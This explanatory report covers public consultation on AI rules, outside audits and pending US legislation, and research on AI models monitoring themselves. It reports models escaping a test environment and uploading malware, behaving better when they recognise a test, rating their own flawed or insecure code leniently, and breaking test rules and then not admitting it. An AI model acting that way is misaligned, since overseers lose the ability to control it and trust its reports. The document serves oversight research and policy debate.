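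Anthropic has also held discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. One discussion led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved much less often on several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. People with specialist knowledge can evidently give a developer useful ideas, but Anthropic chose whom to invite and held no vote.

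### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme first funded 10 outside teams across 12 countries to experiment with public input, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), and the company then set up its own team for this work. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes that team's main study so far, which involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

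These participants looked at prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt and could add their own. They did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

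The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public supports the Model Spec. Many of its rules are vague enough to justify several rankings, and OpenAI acknowledges that the AI model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted them. A different set of prompts could also have produced a different figure.

Researchers and AI models drafted changes based on the disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the company's decisions:

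| Subject | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted clearer wording, which allows it whatever the politician, party or topic | The old wording was open to interpretation |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Declined, though many participants wanted more of it | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Put off, though a large share supported it | Need for more research and safeguards |

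The change that OpenAI adopted mostly clarified what it already allowed. In the other two cases, participants wanted something the company was not ready to permit, and it declined. Its caution is defensible, because someone comparing four answers to one prompt is not thinking about what happens when a campaign sends a personal message to each of a million voters. The refusals also do not look especially self-serving, since both requests would have let customers do more with the product.

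OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it cannot be sure that it interpreted their views correctly. It also says it is less likely to accept public changes to its highest-ranking rules. But it published the changes it refused, its reasons and the data, which is more feedback than people got from any of the three governments that Aaronson and Moreno studied.

OpenAI's newer work has been research. In January, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, which participants in the same study had rated or written. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for instance, participants wanted answers to include evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. On average, they rated a clear, one-sided stance as something to avoid.

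To check whether the criteria captured what people wanted, the team asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The criteria predicted which of two answers a person preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched about 75% of the comparisons in the crowd's combined ranking, so they are a better guide to average opinion than to what any one person wants. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and the team warns that it often reflects the dominant views. OpenAI released both versions as research tools and says the criteria do not represent its own views.

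### Sending an AI agent to deliberate

Few people have time to discuss every rule for every model. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could do it for them. The team, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, had an agent interview each person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A separate AI, the Policy Writer, drafted the policy and revised it as the discussion went on.

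The team first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents represented simulated people, whose backgrounds and answers came from a language model. The agents wrote rules for large groups of AI agents working together, and they agreed almost immediately. In 90% of cases, the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy, but they also found it in 69% of policies from groups where no agent represented them. Nearly everybody likes general statements, which is a reason to be wary of any consultation that reports high agreement.

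The researchers therefore switched to a task that forced agents to compete. Each group had to divide a budget among four priorities on a subject such as privacy or deepfakes. They ran 5,947 of these discussions, again with simulated people, and varied the agents' instructions.

They measured influence by comparing the budget a person wanted with the one the group adopted. Suppose the subject is privacy:

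| Priority | Person wants | Group adopts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before companies use personal data | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Limits on government surveillance | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Using as little data as possible | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Ownership of personal data | 10% | 25% | 15 |

The differences add up to 30. Each point moved from one priority to another is counted twice in that total, so it is halved to 15, and the score is 100 − 15 = 85. A score of 100 means the group adopted exactly what the person wanted.

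A score can also be high by chance, because many budgets are similar. In a follow-up experiment of 6,000 discussions, in which only Google's Gemini models represented people, the average score was 75.0. When the team compared the same people's wishes with budgets from groups in which they had no agent, the average was 68.8. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised the average score by about 6 points.

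Agents gained influence in both experiments when their instructions told them to write more or cooperate less. In the follow-up, every extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, and every step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. At that rate, an agent told to write 100 words per message would gain about 3.4 points over one told to write five, which is more than half the benefit of having an agent at all.

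Stating the person's preferences in numbers added about 2.5 points, and exaggerated numbers worked no better than accurate ones. Agents that spoke last did better than those that spoke first. Telling an agent to rely on logic rather than personal stories made no measurable difference. In the main experiment, which used models from five companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

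These effects would be a problem in a real consultation. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, would get more of what they wanted. If everybody learned the same tricks, the advantage would presumably disappear and the discussions would become longer and less friendly. An organiser could limit the length of messages, rotate the speaking order and give everyone the same model, but that would give them even more control over the process.

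### How 746 people rated their agents

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. They analyzed 746 US adults after excluding 68 who failed an attention check. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, their own agent spoke for them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

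People liked speaking for themselves best, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, followed by agents at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. The researchers' main claim is that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The table shows how far each process scored above the single AI in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings varied.

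| Measure | Agents | Direct discussion | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three | 0.33 | 0.57 | About 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | About 40% |

The last two shares follow from the effects the team reported. The 68% is thus the most favourable of three satisfaction results, though agents beat the single AI on all three. On fairness, the small difference between agents and direct discussion could be due to chance.

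The "direct discussion" was also a weak comparison, because nobody in the experiment talked to another person. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, but they had to imagine that discussion. The results therefore can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly.

The questionnaires also measured how people felt about budgets that had no real consequences. Most participants said their agent represented them accurately, but one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. People changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them, by 13.9 points on average compared with 15.4, which is a drawback if discussion is partly meant to let people reconsider. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

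### Does company-run input count as oversight?

An overseer needs information, independence, power and accountability to the people affected. Participants in these exercises had very little of any of them, mainly because the company chose the question, chose who took part and decided what to do with their answers.

OpenAI asked people which answers they preferred. It did not ask them whether to release the model, and it did not show them safety tests or incident reports. OpenAI's study was about aligning a model with people's values, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes from giving people collective control. Collective control also depends on which decisions are open to people and how their input affects the outcome.

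The samples left out some of the people with the most at stake. Anthropic excluded Americans who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI excluded people who could not read English. Both companies had practical reasons for these restrictions, but AI can affect people who have never used a chatbot, for example when a bank uses a model to assess their loan applications.

Most importantly, the company decides what to do with the public's answers. Neither company promised in advance to adopt the result, and either could stop asking at any time. *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that organisations can take up the input they like while keeping control of the agenda. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that major developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way.

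OpenAI's study was a fairly open consultation. Collective Constitutional AI gave people more influence, but only over an experimental model. To count as oversight, such an exercise would need an independent organiser and a company that had bound itself to follow the result, or at least to respond to it publicly. Anthropic has not made even a modest commitment of this kind about its constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic promise to consult a named employee and the latest Claude model before every change, and to say publicly if it overrules them. That would limit the company a little but would not give the public a say.

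Somebody also has to check that the model obeys the rules. Anthropic reported this summer that its Mythos 5 model had uploaded malware to a real public software library after wrongly concluding that it was working on a simulated internet. The upload arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, and a public vote on the rules would not have prevented it. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that Claude does not follow the constitution 100% of the time.

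Companies can reply that their exercises cover choices that no law does. No statute governs how a chatbot should discuss a universal basic income or when it should admit uncertainty, yet OpenAI notes that a model's default behaviour has a powerful effect. In the United States, legislators may never be able to settle many of these questions, because regulating the contents of the documents that set a model's rules conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026). Asking a thousand outsiders is an improvement if the alternative is that employees decide alone.

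That is a good reason for companies to ask the public, but it does not explain why companies should also choose the questions and judge the answers. Frazier proposes a citizens' council that would separate those jobs. The council would choose constitutions for developers that want certain federal contracts. Anyone who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit a constitution, and a federal testing body would evaluate models trained on the ones the council chose.

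For now, people mostly have to wait for an invitation to take part, because both companies recruited their participants, though OpenAI also accepts comments through feedback forms. Campaigners and researchers can also analyse the data that both companies have published, for instance to check whether a different cut-off would have included an idea that the company left out.

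## Checking outside testing and audits of AI models

A public vote on a model's rules achieves little if nobody outside the company can check whether the model follows them. The public may learn little from developers' frequent reply that outsiders have already tested their models, even when it is true, because those outsiders could be a government laboratory with weeks of access or a contractor with a few days and a confidentiality agreement.

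*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's claims about safety and security, using deep access to information the developer keeps private. Publishing more documents can't replace such an audit, because developers have good reasons to keep some details confidential and only an expert can interpret them. The paper grades audits on four levels, from a time-limited look at one system to continuous checking that should work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. It concludes that even the best outside assessments today lack features that are standard in older industries.

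### Four questions about any examiner

**Who chose the auditor, and who pays?** An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the client. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team re-check some of their readings. They report in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013) that these auditors were 80% less likely to record a false pass, and that the factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

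The conclusions an examiner can draw depend on what they could see. Someone who can only send questions to a finished chatbot learns how it answers those questions. Testing a version without the usual safeguards shows what the model could do if a user got round them. Training records, incident logs and interviews with staff can show whether the company follows its own procedures.

When METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. Readers had no way to tell whether OpenAI had removed anything.

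**Can the examiner delay or stop a release?** If not, a bad result matters only if the developer, a regulator or the public acts on it.

### Before release, in use and after an incident

The AI Security Institute distinguishes three times when someone can check a model. Testing before release can prevent harm, but the tester has to guess how people will use the model. Monitoring during use shows what actually happens, but the developer or deployer usually holds the records. An investigation after an incident can trace a particular failure if the company reported it and kept the evidence.

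Experts interviewed by the institute disagreed about how far monitoring during use can prevent harm. Some safeguards can block or reverse a suspicious action as well as record it. But a monitor that checks only actions may fail to detect the purpose behind a series of steps that each look harmless.

A model can also cause problems before its release, because developers use new models internally first. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not meant to access (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A test scheduled just before the public launch would have come too late to prevent this.

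### How today's examiners compare

| Examiner | Who chooses and pays | Access | Publication | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Whatever the developer agrees to | Some results | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Whatever the developer agrees to | Some results | None |
| Private evaluator | Usually the developer chooses, and payment varies | Set by contract | Set by contract | None |
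| Developer's own safety team | Developer | Potentially everything | Developer decides | As much as the executives allow |

Developers can decline to give Britain's AI Security Institute their next model, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, even though they cannot cut its budget. The institute cannot approve or ban a model, so "tested by the AI Security Institute" does not mean that the institute judged the model safe.

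The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast. Voluntary testing can be useful. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Both the center and the company wanted those flaws fixed, so a finding that called for a six-month delay would be a harder test of the arrangement.

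A government examiner may also have to keep companies' information secret. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June, would have written the center into law for three years, with $100 million a year. It would also have barred the center from publishing information that companies shared with it unless they consented, and barred governments from using that information to regulate them. These protections encourage companies to share information, but the public might never learn of a danger the center found.

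Private evaluators vary too much to be judged as a group, so it helps to check each report for a statement about payment, access and editorial control. If there is none, readers can't assume that the evaluator worked independently.

Developers also publish their own risk reports, often called system cards, and their executives decide what the public reads. An outside review can make such a report more credible. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. In its published assessment, METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning.

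### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes test results less reliable because the model may behave better in tests than in real use. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 4% of the tasks it believes are real and in none of the tasks it believes are tests. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 2%. If the next version differs only in recognising 90% of the tests, they will measure 0.4%, and the model will look five times safer even though it breaks its rules just as often in real use.

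This mostly affects tests of how a model chooses to behave. One common kind is the honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. The experts that the AI Security Institute interviewed disagreed about how much honeypot results mean. Tests of ability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, are less affected because a model that succeeds has shown that it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might have held back.

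A better test score could mean that the model has improved or that it has become better at detecting tests. A good test report therefore states how often the model seemed to identify its situation as a possible test and compares its behaviour with records from real use.

### The audit rules proposed in Congress

The June draft would have made every large frontier developer hire a licensed auditor every six months. In July the safety rules moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which keeps that duty only for the very largest companies. The table compares the June draft with the July bill, as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

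| | June draft | H.R. 9925 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditors | All large developers, every six months | Very large developers only, with a report at least every six months |
| Other large developers | Same rule | Yearly audit, with no licence needed |
| Access to records, staff and systems | Yes, with security limits | Yes, with security limits |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the audit rules | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
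| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

Under H.R. 9925, a large developer is one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large developer took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

The yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a document describing how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

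The bill defines "good enough" as a level of protection at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore accept a real chance of disaster if it expected large benefits, and the bill gives no method for weighing benefits such as new medicines against a small chance of mass deaths. Matt Schruers, who heads the industry group CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he suggested drawing on established standards bodies.

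Developers would still choose and pay both kinds of auditor. For the yearly audit, neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. These rules would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer that disliked a report could hire a different auditor the following year. According to Keith, Utah legislators are considering the same problem for their own audit rules.

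The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees competition between auditors as an advantage. It expects the market to attract former AI company engineers and insurance experts, who would build track records. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments would set goals and licensed private regulators would compete to meet them. Competition helps the public only if lenient auditors lose business, but developers may prefer lenient auditors.

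H.R. 9925 tries to counter this through licensing. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. But people harmed by such a model could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. If the assessment was careless, they would have to rely on Commerce to punish the verifier.

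Both kinds of auditor could ask for unredacted records and speak to staff. Developers could require the yearly auditor to work on their premises and could restrict its note-taking. Verifiers would have to describe any serious limits on their access in their reports, so outsiders could see when a company had held something back.

The rules on publication are better than those in most private contracts. A verifier would send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a copy with sensitive details removed. It would have to justify the deletions, and an attorney general could ask Commerce to review them. The public could not get the original report from Commerce through a records request.

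Under the bill, verifiers could not stop a release. A developer would have 14 days to tell its verifier how it planned to act on the recommendations, and the verifier would then say whether it considered the plan adequate. The bill sets no specific penalty for an inadequate plan, though later regulations might require action. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only when a catastrophic risk was present or impending. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

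The bill's coverage could also become outdated. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover them until Congress changed the law.

Trahan's planned revision would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Sam Liccardo told a September conference that both large developers and safety advocates already supported outside audits, as Saxena reported. On the December panel, two of the three speakers did not expect Congress to pass a broad AI law within a year, and the third, Schruers, doubted that any legislation would be comprehensive.

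### California and the European Union

California's frontier safety law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish their assessment of its catastrophic risks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though they don't have to use any. They must report critical incidents within 15 days, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

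H.R. 9925 would therefore be stricter than California law on audits and on how quickly incidents must be reported. It would also override state rules on both subjects, and *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the override could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties meant to replace those rules.

The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. It doesn't require a yearly outside audit. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they should use independent evaluators in many cases.

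On paper, the EU's AI Office does well on three of the four questions, unlike the British and American testing bodies. It can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts, it has a legal right to access, and it can act on the results. It does less well on publication, because officials must protect trade secrets. Its enforcement powers are also new, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

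### What the industry has proposed

Several AI leaders now say they want outside checks, but they disagree about who should have the final word. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the September accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as mostly voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company can usually ignore its auditor's findings under a voluntary accord.

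In July, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies had already signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would be needed to check any agreement to slow down, though the letter does not create an examiner to do the checking.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation to require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. His proposal would give outsiders more power than any other from the industry, because evaluators would be present during development and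 a public authority could act on their findings.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed to measure progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Even with a good measure, someone would still have to decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and the public would gain no new overseer if the companies decided this among themselves.

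Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry gets regulation written to suit itself, for instance through rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. The charge is worth considering, because Anthropic would gain if expensive rules kept smaller competitors away, and large companies have more lawyers and lobbyists to influence the details of those rules.

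Supporters of such rules can argue that they fall mainly on the leading AI companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of H.R. 9925, says the bill covers only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and spares start-ups. Its audits do apply only once a company has spent $1 billion in three years. Its duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents cover frontier developers of any size, but few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model. Amodei's waiting period would also disadvantage the leading companies most, by giving rivals time to catch up.

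Readers can judge a rule better by checking whether its final text lets an independent body act against the companies that proposed it than by examining either side's motives. By that standard, the government's power to block training is hard to describe as a favour to Anthropic. A rule that let companies set their own limits and hire friendly auditors would fit Sacks's description much better.

### What insiders can tell the public

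Outside examiners can miss what a company hides from them, so sometimes only employees can report a failure, and they have a lot to lose by doing so. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

The June draft would have protected current and former employees and contractors who reported AI-related breaches of federal law to a regulator, Congress or a manager. Workers fired for reporting could have won their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could have waived these rights. But the draft would not have protected workers who went to a journalist, and it required a reasonable belief that someone had broken federal law. Since few federal laws cover frontier AI, an employee who reported something dangerous but legal might have had no protection.

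H.R. 9925 has none of these protections. This also weakens its audits, because an engineer may fear losing her job if she speaks frankly to an auditor.

California's law covers dangers that are not illegal, but it protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. They are protected when they report a substantial danger to the authorities or a manager. A salesperson who found the same evidence would have to rely on older, general whistleblower laws. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

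Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill protecting employees who disclose problems in the coming session, according to Keith. The version that failed in 2026 would have let whistleblowers sue, Broadband Breakfast reported. An employee thinking of coming forward should see a lawyer before copying documents or contacting anyone, since protection often depends on who receives the report.

California's law lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and H.R. 9925 would create a confidential federal equivalent. In both cases officials must read developers' reports but can choose whether to read the public's, so a report with dates, screenshots and a clear account of the harm is more likely to get attention.

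## Testing whether AI models can monitor themselves

Whistleblowers and auditors see only a small part of what an AI agent does. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a code editor, and it can take thousands of steps with nobody watching. Developers therefore also use language models to review agents' steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this practice is now common, but that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening. Using the model that took the action as the reviewer often takes the least compute, because it has already processed the conversation. For example, a coding agent may write a change to a program and then advise whether to accept it.

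### Four ways to check an action

When a company says its model "checks its own work", it could mean any of several arrangements, and a good test result for one is weak evidence about the others.

| Who checks | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, in the same conversation | An agent writes code, then rates it | Have it rate the same code in a fresh conversation and compare |
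| The same model, in a fresh conversation | A new session receives only the code | Plant errors and count how many it finds |
| A different model | Another developer's model receives the code | Compare its ratings with known results |
| The same model, answering questions afterwards | Someone asks the agent whether it broke any rules | Compare its answers with a log of what it did |

Each of these tests needs an answer key that doesn't come from the model, such as the result of running the code.

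### Showing a model the same action in two places

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to judge an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

The researchers asked for ratings in three formats. In the baseline, the user presented the action and asked the model to score it, usually from 0 to 10. In the second, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a score. In the third, the model produced the action and scored it in a single reply. The researchers compared scores for the same action across formats, so differences in quality could not explain the results.

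The researchers used four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. One consisted of bug fixes for real software, where the project's own tests showed whether each fix worked. In another, the researchers added code comments designed to lead models to write something insecure, and kept only the cases where a model did. They also wrote 200 computer-use scenarios, half involving phishing or scam emails, and estimated the risk in each. The last set gave models control of a simulated company's email, where they could leak confidential documents.

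All the models showed the bias, though not on every task. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve insecure code when the conversation presented the code as the model's own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large differences in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

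### Measuring how well a monitor ranks code

The clearest figures come from the bug fixes, because the tests showed which ones worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen working fix higher than a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half.

Suppose the monitor rates three working fixes 9, 8 and 6, and two failed ones 7 and 3. It correctly ranks five of the six pairs that contain one working and one failed fix. Its only mistake is to put the failed fix rated 7 above the working fix rated 6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If it were more lenient towards the worst fix, rating it 7 instead of 3, it would get two pairs wrong and its AUROC would fall to 4/6, or 0.67. Adding one point to every original rating would leave the AUROC at 0.83.

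In the baseline format, the AUROC was 0.99, so the monitor misranked about one pair in 100. It fell to 0.92 (about 8 misranked pairs in 100) when the fix appeared as the model's earlier message, and to 0.89 (about 11) when the model wrote and rated the fix in one reply. The models raised their ratings of failed fixes, which a reviewer most needs to catch, more than their ratings of working ones. Equal leniency towards all code could not have caused the fall in AUROC.

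### Labels, reasoning and ready-made examples

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The researchers left insecure code in the user's message and said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or didn't say who had. Each model's average scores were typically within half a point of each other. Khullar and colleagues think the bias depends on the model having just produced the action, which works like a commitment that a statement about authorship doesn't recreate. This is still a hypothesis, because they have not found the cause inside the models.

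*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found that labels do affect the scores models give. Ten newer models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200. They wrote no text, so none could recognise its own style. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores, but this preference largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge. The researchers then labelled selections as "your own" or another model's, sometimes falsely. All ten models gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own", by about 0.4 points on average on a scale from 1 to 7, whichever model had made them.

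The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because both label effects are small. A gap of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of Khullar's ten-point scale. Khullar's team found much larger shifts when the action appeared as the model's own message. Labels may also influence judgments of stories more than judgments of code, because stories are a matter of taste and code can be judged by whether it works.

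A model's role can also affect how it assigns blame. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026), models read the same record of a failure twice, once as the agent and once as an outside auditor. As the agent, they tended to blame outside causes for failures that they blamed on the agent when auditing. The researchers made the cases deliberately ambiguous, so neither answer was provably wrong.

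Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Haste is therefore an unlikely explanation, since a model that reasons for longer still treats the action as its own. The bias did weaken in some cases with long reasoning, and the team suspects this was because the extra text made the action look less like something the model had just written.

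Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by other models or people. These tests can overstate a self-monitor's accuracy because they leave out its own actions, which it rates most leniently. When a model rated another model's bug fixes in the two self-attributing formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who ran only that test would expect the monitor to misrank one pair in 100, but in real use it would misrank 8 or 11.

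The developer might also set the wrong pass mark. Suppose no failed fix in the ready-made collection scores above 4, so the developer approves anything rated 5 or more. If the model gives its own failed fixes two extra points, some will score 6 and pass.

The bias can appear even with ready-made examples, as it did in the 200 computer-use situations. With ready-made essays, the results varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient on average when the essay appeared to be its own, while Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher.

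The tasks were short and simple, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5, are well behind today's leading models. Khullar and colleagues say they do not know how much the bias matters when an agent works for hours on a realistic job.

### Using a fresh conversation or a different model

Starting a fresh conversation does not make a model a good reviewer, though it is the obvious remedy for a bias that depends on the original conversation. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them.

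| Review | Errors found | Complaints that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 27% | 32% |
| Same conversation, one review | 28% | 26% |
| Same conversation, second review | 23% | 21% |

A second look was more useful in a fresh conversation than in the original one. But the fresh conversation had no clear advantage over a single review in the original conversation, and it still missed nearly three-quarters of the errors. Song first reported that the fresh conversation had a clear advantage over every alternative, but withdrew most of that claim after finding that the advantage came from one of three runs. This is a small study by one person, and its planted errors may differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own.

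Using a different model removes self-attribution as well as the old conversation. In the bug-fix tests, the bias was strongest when a model rated its own code. The replacement should ideally come from another developer, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several studies in which AI judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them. However, an outside model may lack information about why the agent did something.

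### Asking a model what it did

Current AI models are unreliable sources on their own actions. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of rule-breaking in its own cybersecurity tests. The institute ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. Each test had explicit limits, and nobody prompted the models to break them.

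All five models broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The real rates could be higher, because the institute found the cases with an automated monitor that may have missed some. It had revised the monitor several times and checked it against examples that people had found.

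When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often called a forbidden action acceptable. Some of these answers may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules rather than lies, the institute notes, but either way they give wrong information to anyone who relies on them.

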